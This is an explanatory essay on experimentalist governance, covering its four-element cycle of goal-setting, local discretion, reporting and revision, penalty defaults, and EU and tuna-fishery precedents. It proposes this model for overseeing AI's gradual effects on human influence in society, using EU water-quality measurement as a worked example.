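# Experimentalist governance as a way to oversee AI's effects on society

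## What experimentalist governance is and why it is proposed for AI

Experimentalist governance is a way of making public rules for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Central and local bodies agree on a provisional goal, which the local bodies pursue in their own way. They report what happened, their peers compare the results, and the participants then revise the goal and the rules. Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin of the University of Amsterdam developed the best-known version of the idea, mostly by studying the European Union.

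Many bodies make rules for artificial intelligence, but few of those rules are settled. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) surveys several of these bodies. NIST, the US standards agency, has committed to regularly reviewing its AI framework with public comment. China imposed binding interim measures on generative AI providers in August 2023. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and will be difficult to amend as a whole, though officials can change parts of it through delegated acts, technical standards and a code of practice. Companies, employers, schools and courts also shape AI's effects on society when they decide how to use it. None of these bodies can be sure which rules will work, and some of the harm may build up slowly through decisions that each look harmless.

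Slow harm is a particular problem for learning by small steps. Charles Lindblom's classic account of incremental policy-making assumes that decision-makers find out what each step did. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) points out that harms from AI are hard to observe, so it matters whether decision-makers have any way to learn of the public consequences. In an experimentalist regime, they learn of them through the reporting loop, in which local reports are compared and the comparison can lead to a change in the goals, measures or rules.

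### The four elements

*Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) defines the method by four elements. A school district can illustrate them, and *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017) also uses one as an example. Suppose a district wants every child to read well by the age of nine.

1. Central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, provisionally set a framework goal (a broad aim that they expect to revise) and measures of progress toward it. The district, its schools and some parents' groups settle on reading well by nine, and on the share of pupils who pass a yearly test.
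2. The local units, meaning the bodies that carry out the goal, have broad discretion over how to pursue it. One school hires tutors. Another retrains its teachers, and a third lengthens the school day.
3. In return for this freedom, each local unit reports regularly and takes part in peer review, a comparison of its results and methods with those of others pursuing the same goal. The school with tutors reports the largest gain. Teachers visiting from the other two schools find that the tutors have drilled pupils on the test, and that children who joined in the middle of the year never sat it.
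4. The participants use the review to revise the goal, the measures and the procedures for deciding. The district replaces part of the test with questions on an unfamiliar text, counts the late arrivals, and gives their parents a place in the next round of goal-setting. The other schools try tutoring without the drill, and the cycle starts again.

A district that only ranked the three schools by their scores would have copied the drilling along with the tutoring. People who knew the work found the fault in the measure during their visit. Sabel and Simon expect local units to explain themselves in this setting, to peers as well as superiors. The units must show that they considered alternatives and that they are making progress or plausible adjustments.

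Experimentalist governance is somewhat looser than the word "experiment" suggests. Tony Ditta, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School after an interview with Sabel, notes that it has no well-defined treatment and control groups. The policy in operation is the experiment, and the people living under it can comment on how it is going. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) also treats AI policies as hypotheses, but recommends trying them in simulation before anyone applies them. Simulation spares people the early failures, but it simplifies the world and may leave out the slow social effects of AI.

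Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, add that the four elements are functions, and that none of them belongs to one fixed type of institution. A single peer review might compare national approaches, give campaigners material to challenge their own government, and show where officials lack the skills to do the job. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals that came into force in 1989, the same technical committees investigate, report and adjust the rules. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, describe how these committees of industrial users, regulators and standard-setters visit plants to evaluate substitutes, write progress reports, and grant exemptions or extra time where no substitute will do. The treaty's secretariat, with six to eight programme officers, mainly pools information.

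Institutions can also perform these functions without naming them. Ditta recounts how Illinois handed control of Chicago's failing public schools to local councils after 1989, when fewer than half of the students were graduating. The councils hired new principals, who changed curricula and teaching. The district promoted successful principals into its own administration, where they took over budgeting and operations so that other principals could concentrate on instruction. These promotions partly served the functions of comparison and revision. Graduation rates rose and racial gaps narrowed over the next three decades, but much else changed in Chicago during that time, and this is one favourable case, which Sabel picked as a source of hope. Someone judging an AI regime therefore needs to look at what its offices do, because one with "peer review" in its title may not compare anything.

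### From American public law to the European Union

Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, presented the idea as a theory of American government. Local bodies would use their own knowledge to fit solutions to their circumstances, while regional and national bodies would require them to share what they learned with others facing similar problems. Dorf and Sabel saw this emerging in nuclear plant safety, community policing, military procurement and child protection. The idea's philosophical inspiration came from John Dewey, who wanted citizens to treat policies as working hypotheses. Its practical models came from industry. Sabel and Simon name Toyota's production system and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme, and Ditta gives the example of the Andon cord, which lets an assembly worker who spots a defect stop the line and start a search for the root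 cause.

In 2007 Sabel and Zeitlin argued that the EU had developed the same cycle without planning to, roughly between the mid-1980s and 2000, in fields as different as electricity, drug authorisation and employment policy. Their examples of framework goals included full employment and "good water status". After editing a volume of EU case studies in 2010, they generalised the argument in *Experimentalist governance* (2012), claiming that volatility and uncertainty were overwhelming conventional hierarchical regulation and that provisional frameworks were one significant response.

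These studies make a better case that the design exists than that it works. In their 2007 paper, Sabel and Zeitlin describe the institutions as their designers intended them, and say that the available evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of effectiveness. De Burca and colleagues also decline to evaluate successes and failures. Even the design's existence is open to argument. According to the summary at European Sources Online, the cases in the 2010 volume allow contrasting interpretations, and some might revert to more familiar types of governance. In a symposium on that volume, Fossum considers the concept a useful heuristic for complex and diverse political systems, but probes its assumptions about how individual participants behave and its relation to hierarchy.

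### When its authors expect it to work

Sabel and Zeitlin name two conditions for experimentalist governance, which they consider quite minimal. The first is strategic uncertainty, meaning that policy-makers recognise that they do not know how to achieve their declared goals and cannot rely on their usual instincts, such as more market or more planning, to find out. Sabel and Simon extend the uncertainty to the goals themselves, because what people want from a policy depends partly on facts that nobody has yet discovered. The second condition is that power is spread so that no single actor can impose a preferred solution without taking account of the others. Bargaining over fixed positions may then turn into joint problem-solving, since the actors are unsure what to demand and none of them can dictate the outcome.

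AI policy seems to meet the condition of uncertainty easily in objective terms, but the theory also needs policy-makers to admit the uncertainty, and they may not. It is harder to judge whether AI policy meets the condition on power. No government can set AI rules for the whole world, which favours an experimentalist regime between countries. Within one supply chain, however, a developer may have little need to consider the views of the hundreds of firms that depend on its model.

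De Burca and colleagues, writing about global regimes, propose further conditions. They suggest that governments must be unable to write and monitor a comprehensive set of rules, but must not be deadlocked over basic principles. The method works best with a thin consensus, in which the parties agree on principles but leave open how to carry them out. They also expect it to need the cooperation of civil society groups. Where key actors would rather not cooperate, they think it unworkable without the threat of a penalty default, an outcome that all parties fear and will get if they fail to share information and agree on rules. They offer these conditions as hypotheses, but the need for a thin consensus is already a difficulty for AI, because people who agree that humans should keep some control over their society may disagree about whether that includes keeping human judges or human shop assistants.

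### Central rules, markets and obedient agents

The familiar alternative to experimentalist governance is for a central authority to write and enforce detailed rules. *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* (Sabel and Simon, 2011) discusses a standard American example, the Clean Air Act's requirement that polluters cut emissions to the level of the "best available" technology. The regulator has to identify that technology for many industrial processes, using information that private firms have reasons to withhold, and the requirement ignores large differences in firms' compliance costs. Detailed rules also become outdated, and a conventional bureaucracy then tends either to punish people who depart from them or to ignore the departures, neither of which improves the rules. An experimentalist regime lets people depart from a rule if they announce that they are doing so,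 which triggers a review. If the reviewers agree with the departure, they rewrite the rule. In the case of AI, a requirement that a person approve every automated loan decision might protect borrowers at one bank but lead to a clerk approving everything at another. The regulator would have to compare the two banks to find out where the requirement was working.

Market incentives avoid much of this central detail. With tradeable pollution permits, the regulator fixes the total amount of pollution and issues allowances that add up to it. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so, and firms with high costs buy allowances, so the cheapest reductions happen first without an official having to find them. Sabel and Simon accept that such tools have their uses, but object that they focus on prices and static efficiency and pay too little attention to learning and to "weak signals" of risk. Such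 a market also needs a quantity to trade, and there is no unit for a citizen's influence over the state. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes something closer to a market in regulation, in which government-authorised private bodies would set standards for AI developers and audit them. These bodies would be largely free to choose their methods, subject to periodic licence reviews, and competition between them is meant to uncover better ways of governing. An experimentalist would welcome the variety but also require the bodies to explain their results to one another, since competitors may prefer not to share what they learn from their failures.

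Delegation is closer to how most people picture democratic administration. A legislature (the principal) sets a goal, an agency (the agent) carries it out, and the legislature checks that it obeyed. This works if the principal knows what it wants precisely enough to recognise disobedience. Sabel and Zeitlin think that often nobody does. They draw on work by Nicolaides and colleagues, who set out to apply the ordinary principal-agent model to national administrations carrying out EU policy. In that analysis, an administration that departs from its instructions for selfish reasons will sometimes reveal an option that the EU had overlooked and prefers to its own. Checking for obedience would suppress that discovery. Under peer review, the administration has to justify its choice to people who know enough to judge the explanation, and their judgment may then change the rule. The obvious drawback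 is that courts and citizens have a less definite standard to hold officials to when the rule can change. Sabel and Zeitlin take that worry seriously, particularly for fundamental rights, and their answer depends on the reviews being public and demanding.

### Polycentric governance and what experimentalism adds

Oversight of AI by many rule-makers is better described at first as polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making bodies take account of one another. Having many rule-makers is not enough to make a regime experimentalist. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea of polycentric governance in 1961 to explain American metropolitan areas, where overlapping towns, counties and agencies looked chaotic to reformers. According to the wording quoted in *Polycentrism*, the separate centres adjust to one another by competing, by contracting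 and cooperating, or by turning to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts. In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom gave a more precise definition, in which many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change legal relationships, and none has an ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. Whether such centres work as a connected system is an empirical question in each case, according to a passage from the 1961 article quoted by McGinnis.

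Experimentalism includes a duty to report, compare and revise. De Burca and colleagues contrast it with the communities Elinor Ostrom studied, which manage shared resources such as fisheries. In those communities, local knowledge often stays tacit and there is almost no organising centre. In an experimentalist regime, local actors must give reasons for their choices and usually justify the outcomes by agreed measures, while a centre pools the information and organises the review. Without this duty, two AI regulators might watch each other closely for years, and borrow each other's phrases, without either having to explain why its results were worse.

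*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) applies the theory to AI by considering how the EU AI Act will influence other countries. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to spread because firms that want access to the European market adopt them elsewhere too. Crum argues that explaining the Act's influence this way overestimates its global reach and treats the EU's relations with the rest of the world as a competition, whereas experimentalist governance would capture a more cooperative dynamic. Because he is forecasting relations between jurisdictions, his argument does not show whether the Act's own institutions complete the cycle of reporting and revision.

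### Gradual disempowerment

Human influence is the degree to which people's choices, work and consent still shape the economy, culture and the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that society could lose this influence slowly as AI replaces human participation, without any single takeover or coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they have always needed human labour and thought. As AI supplies the labour and thought, both reasons weaken, and a loss of influence in one domain makes losses in the others more likely. The paper says the result could be effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type and identifies uninterrupted technological progress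 as an assumption they share.

Kulveit and colleagues also write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That is a fair reason to consider experimentalism, which is designed for people who cannot write the plan in advance. But gradual disempowerment is a hard case for it, because the experimentalist cycle depends on somebody noticing trouble and on participants being able to correct a mistake in the next round. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which rapid growth and apparent prosperity hide the shift of economic power away from humans. De Burca and colleagues think experimentalism is unlikely to thrive when high and irreversible costs combine with serious distributive conflict and no workable penalty default. This plausibly describes the later stages of gradual disempowerment. An experimentalist regime would have to detect the loss of human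 influence while people still had enough of it to respond.

### Five questions to put to any regime

Because the elements are functions, a designer or an assessor can test for them without first agreeing on what the institutions should look like.

1. Who sets the goal? Central and local bodies should set it together, on the understanding that it is provisional, and people who turn out to be affected should be able to join later. If a legislature fixes the goal and nobody below can propose a change, the regime is ordinary delegation.
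2. Who has discretion? There must be identifiable local units (member states, regulators, companies, or the organisations that deploy AI) with real freedom over means. Where all of them must do the same thing, there will be nothing to compare.
3. Who reports? The duty should fall on every local unit that enjoys the discretion, and should cover results as well as procedures completed. A company that reports how many staff it trained in AI oversight has said nothing yet about whether they ever overruled the system.
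4. Who compares? Somebody has to set the reports side by side and question the differences, with enough knowledge of the work to see through a good score. A supervisor who reads each file separately and checks it for compliance is doing a different job.
5. What gets revised? *Between Niti and Nyaya* supplies a usable test, which is to look for changes in how institutions respond and to discount commitments that they have merely restated. The assessor should be able to name a goal, a measure or a rule that is different now because of something a local unit reported.

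## Making local bodies take part

An experimentalist regime needs local units to report their failures as well as their successes, but they often have good reason not to report failures. Workplace safety in the EU is an example. In mid-1994 only one member state had written all of the EU's safety directives into national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sent 30 formal warnings, decided nine times to take governments to court, and won four rulings. By 1999 compliance had reached 95%, but that figure measured only whether the directives had been written into national law. The Commission lacked the resources to check whether governments applied them. In 1994 the EU had set up an information agency in Bilbao to help fill this gap, using material from national administrations. Sabel and Zeitlin cite research by Stijn Smismans, who found that governments were reluctant to tell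 the agency about bad implementation because they feared the Commission would use the information against them in court.

Removing the threat of punishment would not solve the problem. Sabel and Zeitlin accept that peer review on its own can fail, because local units may ignore its recommendations, take part only as a formality, or report figures that make them look better than they are. A designer therefore needs to apply enough pressure to make taking part the better choice for local units, without making honest reporting too risky.

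### The penalty default

Sabel and Zeitlin's main answer is the penalty default, an idea from contract law that Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced in 1989. Courts need default rules for matters that a contract does not mention, and the standard view is that they should apply the rule most parties would have chosen. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that a rule most parties would reject may work better when one party knows something the other does not. Provided that the parties can easily agree on a different rule, such a default gives the informed party a reason to reveal what it knows.

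Suppose a bakery orders a part for its only oven and will lose a week's trade if the part arrives late, but the seller does not know this. If the seller were liable for all losses by default, the bakery could keep quiet and the seller would treat the order like any other. If the seller is liable only for losses it could have foreseen, the bakery has to mention the oven to be covered. The seller can then send the part by courier or charge more for the risk. The default rule gives the two parties a reason to find the best arrangement, so the court does not need to work it out.

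A contract is usually a single transaction, whereas a regulatory regime has to keep writing rules. The relevant information may be scattered among many parties and change so fast that even the best-informed of them cannot rely on it for long. Sabel and Zeitlin extend the penalty default to this situation. A court or agency threatens to impose a rule that all the parties fear unless they set up a system for vouching for the information they exchange and then act on what they learn. De Burca and colleagues describe the usual penalty as losing control over one's own fate. Unlike the bakery's penalty, which falls only on the party that stayed silent, a penalty on a whole industry also hits the firms that cooperated, so each firm may wait for the others to disclose.

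Sabel and Zeitlin find that the strict penalty default is less common in the EU than what they call a destabilization regime, in which accumulating pressures make the present situation untenable for incumbents. Court rulings, the European Ombudsman's work and peer review can all add to the pressure. Some of it comes from fear and some from seeing a plausible alternative, since a regulator cannot easily claim that a reform is impossible when a neighbouring country has carried it out. The pressure does not have to come from a state, and Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, mention consumer boycotts of non-conforming firms or products.

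### Electricity regulators in Florence

In 1996 the EU began opening national electricity markets to competition. This required decisions about what a company should pay to send power through another country's grid, and who should get scarce capacity on cross-border lines. From 1998 the Commission convened the Florence Electricity Forum, an informal meeting held twice a year. There, national regulators and ministries, grid operators, generators, traders, consumer groups and academics compared national arrangements and looked for common rules.

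The Commission periodically threatened to use its powers over antitrust, mergers and state aid when the talks risked stalling. Burkard Eberlein, who studied the forum closely, observed that competition law could leave an obstructive party worse off than a compromise would. The forum agreed to compensate grid operators for carrying cross-border power, which removed the transit fees that had held back trade. Most countries, especially Germany, at first resisted auctions for capacity because long-term contracts and other administrative methods gave their incumbent companies an advantage over new entrants. By 2000 the participants, including the German government and German companies, had agreed to auctions.

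The threat probably helped, but participants in the capacity talks also had an example to follow, since they referred explicitly to auctions then being set up on the border between France and Spain. On charges, Rangoni and Zeitlin find that the impasse ended only when the Commission proposed legislation in 2001. In substance, however, that legislation codified what the forum had already agreed. The Commission's powers seem to have pushed the parties to settle on terms that came from the forum.

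### Tuna and dolphins

The best-documented case concerns fishing in the eastern tropical Pacific, where dolphins swim above schools of tuna. From the late 1950s, large vessels used the dolphins to find the tuna and encircled both with nets, drowning many of the dolphins. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) draws largely on a study by Richard Parker to describe how the fishing countries reduced the deaths.

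In 1976 the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, founded by coastal states to manage the fishery, began placing observers on tuna vessels to count dolphin deaths and study fishing methods. Few non-American vessels took part. In 1984 the United States changed its law so that countries exporting tuna to it had to show they had a comparable system of regulation, and the American fisheries agency decided that joining the observer programme would be enough. Participation then became widespread. The estimate of dolphins killed by non-American fleets rose from 40,000 in 1985 to 112,000 in 1986, the first year of reliable observation.

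The observers also discovered that crews could save a great many dolphins by using simple release equipment and avoiding practices such as setting nets at sundown or in strong currents. The tuna commission interviewed fishers about what worked and ran workshops to spread the results. Even so, fleets did not adopt the promising methods until the United States made a further threat. In 1988 it embargoed tuna from any country without a programme that met detailed requirements. After a year's grace, a foreign fleet's kill rate could exceed the American rate by no more than 25%, and every foreign vessel had to carry an observer. The tuna commission's seminars became much more frequent and better attended.

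The fishing countries turned these practices into a common programme in the 1992 La Jolla Agreement. They pledged to cut dolphin deaths across the fishery to below 5,000 by 1999, less than a twentieth of the 1986 estimate for the non-American fleets alone. Each qualified vessel received an equal share of the permitted total, and every vessel able to set nets on dolphins had to carry an observer. A panel of tuna commission staff, governments, industry and campaign groups reviewed how the programme was working. The agreement was not legally binding, but de Búrca and colleagues report that all the signatories complied and that mortality rates fell below the lowest the American fleet had previously achieved.

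This is fairly strong evidence for the penalty default, because the threat came in two stages and behaviour changed after each. The first threat produced information and the second got fleets to use it, so a penalty for failing to report may not be enough to make anyone act on the reports. The case also suggests that individual limits could stop firms from waiting for one another, since a captain who wasted the vessel's own allowance could not easily conceal it in the fleet's average. The case is favourable to the penalty default in one respect, though, because an observer could count dead dolphins on the deck without relying on the captain to report the number.

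### Coordination without much compulsion

The EU took a gentler approach to social policy. At a summit in Lisbon in 2000, its leaders adopted the Open Method of Coordination, whose formal design closely follows the experimentalist cycle, including peer review of national plans or reports. But on most subjects the EU could do little about a government that made no progress. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, could issue recommendations on employment policy but not on social inclusion or pensions.

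The weak compulsion was part of the method's appeal. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, note that governments under pressure from high unemployment accepted the method because they did not have to surrender formal powers to the EU. By 2005, many people were concerned that countries had made so little progress towards the Lisbon targets. The Commission proposed replacing much of the joint review with separate talks between itself and each government, but a campaign by social organisations, backed by some governments and the European Parliament, saved the method in social policy.

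Weak sanctions alone do not explain the disappointing results. De Búrca and colleagues count the method among their examples of failed or "pseudo" experimentalism, but they find that it worked differently in different fields. In employment, established groups such as trade unions already had access to policy-makers. They blocked efforts to open the process to others and limited their own contribution. Organisations representing socially excluded people had much less access to begin with, and took part wholeheartedly. Both processes had weak sanctions, and de Búrca and colleagues attribute the difference largely to what each group stood to gain. A designer with few powers can therefore still get useful reports from people whom the existing arrangements leave out, but needs the threat of sanctions to get them from well-placed groups.

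### Could the state take over?

Researchers disagree about why these threats work. Héritier and Lehmkuhl explain cooperation by the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the possibility that legislators or executives will act themselves if voluntary rule-making fails. Firms' responses depend on how likely they think such action is and what form it would take. Héritier and Lehmkuhl summarise a study of the paper and PVC industries in which Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that companies agreed to regulate themselves because they faced the threat of legislation. Without at least a weak threat of this kind, monitoring by campaign groups was not enough to make companies carry out their commitments. Héritier and Lehmkuhl extend the argument to informal bodies such as the Florence Forum, over which the Commission has said it intends to keep control.

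If that is right, experimentalism may be a less novel form of government than it appears. Börzel (2012) raises this kind of doubt in *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, asking how distinct the concept is from existing ones.

Sabel and Zeitlin reply that the shadow of hierarchy works only if the government has a tolerable solution of its own. Employers and unions bargaining under the threat of legislation can estimate what the law would contain and try to improve on it. The parties in Florence could not do this, because the Commission had no workable alternative to offer. Competition law is applied case by case and after the event, so it can forbid an abuse but cannot produce a detailed scheme for pricing cross-border power. New legislation would also leave gaps that national regulators would have to fill together. In Sabel and Zeitlin's view, the parties cooperated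 because the official alternative was so bad. Eberlein's position is between the two. He uses the language of hierarchy but does not think EU authorities could take over managing the European grid.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl's point about likelihood raises a real difficulty for this reply, since people have little reason to fear a measure so destructive that no government would use it. The answer seems to be that a measure can be easy to carry out even if it solves nothing. The Commission could open an antitrust case without knowing how to price electricity, and the United States could close its market without knowing how to free dolphins from nets. In practice, the two mechanisms are hard to separate. The EU's 2003 electricity law created a committee of member states that could impose binding rules if the forum deadlocked. Sabel and Zeitlin call this a penalty default, but Héritier could reasonably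 call it hierarchy.

The disagreement matters for design. If local bodies take part because of the shadow of hierarchy, a regulator must build enough expertise to take over, which would be hard in the case of AI. If a penalty default is enough, the regulator needs only a crude measure that it is able and willing to use.

### What happens as uncertainty falls

Another worry is that experimentalism may not last once it succeeds. When participants have found a solution, they can see who gains and who loses from it, and may go back to fighting over shares. The authorities, now confident that they know what to do, may prefer to set and enforce firm rules. Eberlein drew roughly this conclusion from electricity, where he expected experimentalist methods to become less important over time but not to disappear.

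Rangoni and Zeitlin tested the claim by following EU electricity regulation from the 1990s to 2019, using official documents and 25 interviews. They found no return to hierarchy. Agreement on auctions, for instance, raised the question of which type to use, and then of how to connect regions whose auctions worked differently. One option was a single algorithm that set both prices and flows across all borders. Germany and Denmark tried a looser arrangement that left prices to the national exchanges. Its launch failed twice, and it then gave economically incoherent results. An expert group went on to recommend the single algorithm. The EU agency for energy regulators estimates the algorithm's benefit at about €1 billion a year. EU law made this solution binding in 2015 but also required regular reviews of its performance.

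This is good evidence that one answer tends to raise new questions, at least in electricity, but weaker evidence that people go on revising their answers. On cross-border charges, the same agency recommended a new framework in 2013, and the Commission had not acted on it by the time Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote. Their explanation is that the existing scheme worked reasonably well, involved only about €200 million a year, and was less urgent than other problems. Even if they are right, Eberlein could cite this as a case where experimentation had stopped. Nor had anyone yet amended the newer technical codes, although there were several committees for reviewing them. Rangoni and Zeitlin do not claim that their result holds for every field. In *Architecture and policy-making*, an earlier article on energy, Rangoni (2019) argues that officials can use the same procedures in a more experimentalist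 or a more hierarchical way, depending on how uncertain they are and how widely power is spread. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the statute which way officials are using them.

### Who authorises the threat?

A regime can get its members to cooperate without being democratic. Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, argues that properly judging the approach's contribution to democracy requires more systematic attention to representation. In the tuna case, for example, the threat that changed how Mexican and Venezuelan crews fished came from the US Congress, whose members they could not vote for. The crews gained some voice later, when industry and their governments obtained seats on the review panel.

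Sabel and Zeitlin's defence is that public peer review gives campaigners material to use against their own government, but they acknowledge that this will not automatically produce democratic outcomes. The objection is especially serious for a regime meant to protect human influence. If experts and companies settled the rules among themselves under pressure from an official whom voters could not remove, the regime would reduce that influence further. An elected legislature could at least choose the penalty and decide when it applies, even if it left the detailed rules to others.

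### Judging a threat

These cases suggest three things to check before relying on a threat to make local units take part.

The threat has to be credible. The body making it needs the legal power to carry it out and must be able to withstand the consequences, and the local units have to believe that it would act. The same applies to the Commission's fallback powers over AI developers. The threat may also become less credible over time. A government that pays benefits through one company's AI system will hesitate to order the system's withdrawal, and the company will know that. This is a reason to settle penalties early, while the government can still manage without the system.

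The penalty for refusing to take part has to be severe enough that every important party, including the strongest, would rather cooperate. A fine is too weak if a large developer can treat it as a running cost. The designer also has to consider whether parties could escape the penalty by going elsewhere. When the United States moved to ban all tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins, fleets based in Mexico and Venezuela sold their catch in Latin America and the EU.

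Finally, cooperation has to be a way of avoiding the penalty, and preferably the only way. The later American ban also failed here, because it applied however few dolphins a vessel killed. The governments that kept quiet about workplace safety had a similar problem, since an honest report could be used against them. A designer could protect local bodies that disclose poor results and help correct them, while penalising those that conceal them or refuse to take part. But local bodies may find other ways to avoid the penalty. When EU countries disagreed about whether to accept one another's approval of a medicine, the European Medicines Agency could impose binding arbitration, and it very rarely had to. R. Daniel Kelemen took this to mean that the threat alone had persuaded governments to agree, but Jürgen Feick contended that companies often withdrew their applications when another country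 objected, which avoided arbitration and left the disagreement unresolved.

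## A worked precedent: EU water law and slow degradation

A river's gradual loss of insects is harder to measure than dolphin deaths, which observers on tuna boats could count, and no single year may look much worse than the one before. The EU has tried to oversee this kind of damage since it adopted the Water Framework Directive in 2000. Its water law is therefore a useful precedent for a regime that would have to detect a slow loss of human influence.

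The directive's framework goal is "good water status". According to the European Commission's *Water Framework Directive* page, the goal is both to stop waters from getting worse and to bring Europe's rivers, lakes and groundwater up to good status. Member states originally had until 2015, and in most cases could postpone the deadline to 2027. Under the directive, surface water has good ecological status if the life in it differs only slightly from what would be there without human disturbance. The directive leaves much of the detail to later technical work and the choice of means largely to the member states.

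### One cycle, from plan to assessment

Member states manage water by river basin, so that one plan covers the land draining into the same river system. Every six years, the authorities for each basin identify the human activities putting pressure on the water, monitor its condition, and write a management plan with a programme of measures. They give the public at least six months to comment on the draft. The Commission assesses the finished plans, makes recommendations to each country, and reports to the Council and the European Parliament. The authorities can use the recommendations in their next plans.

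The third round of plans, for 2022 to 2027, shows how long this takes. The European Commission's report on the *implementation of the Water Framework Directive (2000/60/EC) and the Floods Directive* (2025) relies mainly on data that countries collected between 2016 and 2021. Their plans were due by March 2022, but many were late, and the Commission began legal proceedings against every country in breach. It stopped accepting plans for the assessment at the end of September 2023 and issued the report in February 2025. In November 2025 it began a series of "structured dialogues" with governments about what to do next. Germany was the first to conclude one, on 5 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Roswall & Schneider commit to stronger EU water enforcement* (2026). A statement with Belgium's regional ministers followed two weeks later, according to the Commission's *Commission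 & Belgium commit to stronger EU water laws implementation* (2026). By then, some of the measurements were ten years old, and the plans had little more than a year left.

### The Common Implementation Strategy

The directive provides for the plans and reports, but its drafters did not foresee the network of officials and experts that developed around them. In 2001, the member states, Norway and the Commission agreed on a Common Implementation Strategy because they faced the same technical questions and could find few of the answers in the directive.

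Working groups of national officials, scientists, companies and campaign groups do most of the Strategy's work. They draft guidance on questions such as how to classify a lake or identify the pressures on a river. A strategic coordination group plans their work and tries to settle disagreements. Above it, the water directors, who head the national water administrations, meet about twice a year and endorse the results. In the early years, a network of pilot river basins tried out the guidance. The guidance is not legally binding, and its drafters call the texts "living documents" because they expect to change them as countries gain experience. Member states, stakeholders and the Commission also used the Strategy to build part of the reporting loop, by designing the format for electronic reports. Sabel and Zeitlin, drawing on work by the legal scholars Joanne Scott and Jane Holder, treat the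 Strategy as an example of experimentalist governance.

A body that works by consensus can easily leave the most contested points vague. Blandine Boeuf, Oliver Fritsch and Julia Martin-Ortega made a similar criticism in a 2016 study of the directive's exemptions. For instance, a government may postpone the deadline or aim for a lower standard if full compliance would be disproportionately expensive, but the directive does not define "disproportionately". Boeuf and colleagues argue that such ambiguities, which the Strategy did not resolve, left room for governments to weaken the goal. The thin consensus that De Burca and colleagues recommend may have required this vagueness, but here it left open, among other things, how often a country could excuse itself from the goal.

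The EU's Court of Justice settled another ambiguity in 2015. The directive forbids deterioration, but it was unclear whether a river had deteriorated if one of its measurements fell by a class while its overall class stayed the same. An environmental group sued after German authorities approved the deepening of the river Weser for shipping, and the court ruled that such a fall counted as deterioration. The Strategy had by then been running for 14 years without settling what one of the directive's central terms meant.

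### Measuring against an undisturbed state

The directive's method of measurement is its most useful feature for anyone worried about slow change. For each type of water, such as small lowland streams on chalk, scientists establish a reference condition, a fixed description of the undisturbed state. They survey sites that people have barely touched or, where none remain, use models, historical records or expert judgement. They then score each biological feature of a water body by its ecological quality ratio:

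ecological quality ratio = observed value ÷ reference value

Suppose an undisturbed stream of a certain type has 30 families of insects and other invertebrates, and a survey of another stream of that type finds 21. The ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. A ratio near 1 means the stream is close to its natural state, and a ratio near 0 means it is severely damaged. For algae, which multiply in polluted water, scientists invert the fraction so that a lower score still means a worse condition. Each country divides the scale into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. If a country draws the line between good and moderate at 0.75, this stream is moderate and misses the goal.

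The fixed reference matters because small losses accumulate. Imagine a stream that loses 2% of its remaining invertebrate life every year. An inspector who compares each year with the last will always find 98% of the previous figure, and could easily blame the difference on an unlucky sample. After 20 years, 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the original invertebrate life is left. An inspector who uses the reference condition will see that a third has gone, even if no one there remembers how the stream used to be. Someone designing oversight of AI's effect on human influence would have no untouched site to survey, and would have to find a reference some other way. Even for water, a fixed reference can become outdated, since a warming climate may make it impossible to restore the old natural state.

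Countries also have to agree on where "good" begins. If one country draws the line at a ratio of 0.75 and its neighbour at 0.6, the same stream could pass on one side of the border and fail on the other. To prevent this, countries with similar waters convert their national scores to a common scale and compare their class boundaries, a process called intercalibration. A country whose boundary is much laxer than the others has to tighten it. The Commission publishes the agreed boundaries in a formal decision, and the latest one it cites dates from 2024. It credits the exercise with "huge progress", although remaining differences make it hard to compare countries' overall results. Intercalibration is probably the most rigorous peer review in the regime, but it compares how countries measure their rivers and does not establish whose methods of cleaning them work best.

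### One out, all out

A surface water body gets several scores, which may cover algae, larger plants, invertebrates, fish and supporting chemistry. The directive combines them by the "one out, all out" rule, under which the worst score decides the class. If the fish are in moderate condition and everything else is good, the river's ecological status is moderate.

This rule protects against false reassurance, because good results for four elements cannot hide the loss of the fish. But it also makes measurement errors more likely to fail a healthy river. Suppose a river is healthy in all five elements, and each test wrongly fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The river passes all five tests with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so it fails about 41% of the time. If the errors tend to occur together, perhaps because one dry summer disturbs every sample, the failure rate will be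 lower. If they always occur together, it falls to 10%.

Now suppose one element of the river is damaged, and the test for that element misses the damage 10% of the time. The river passes only if that test misses the damage and none of the other four tests gives a false alarm. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%. So the rule rarely passes a damaged river, but it also fails many healthy ones.

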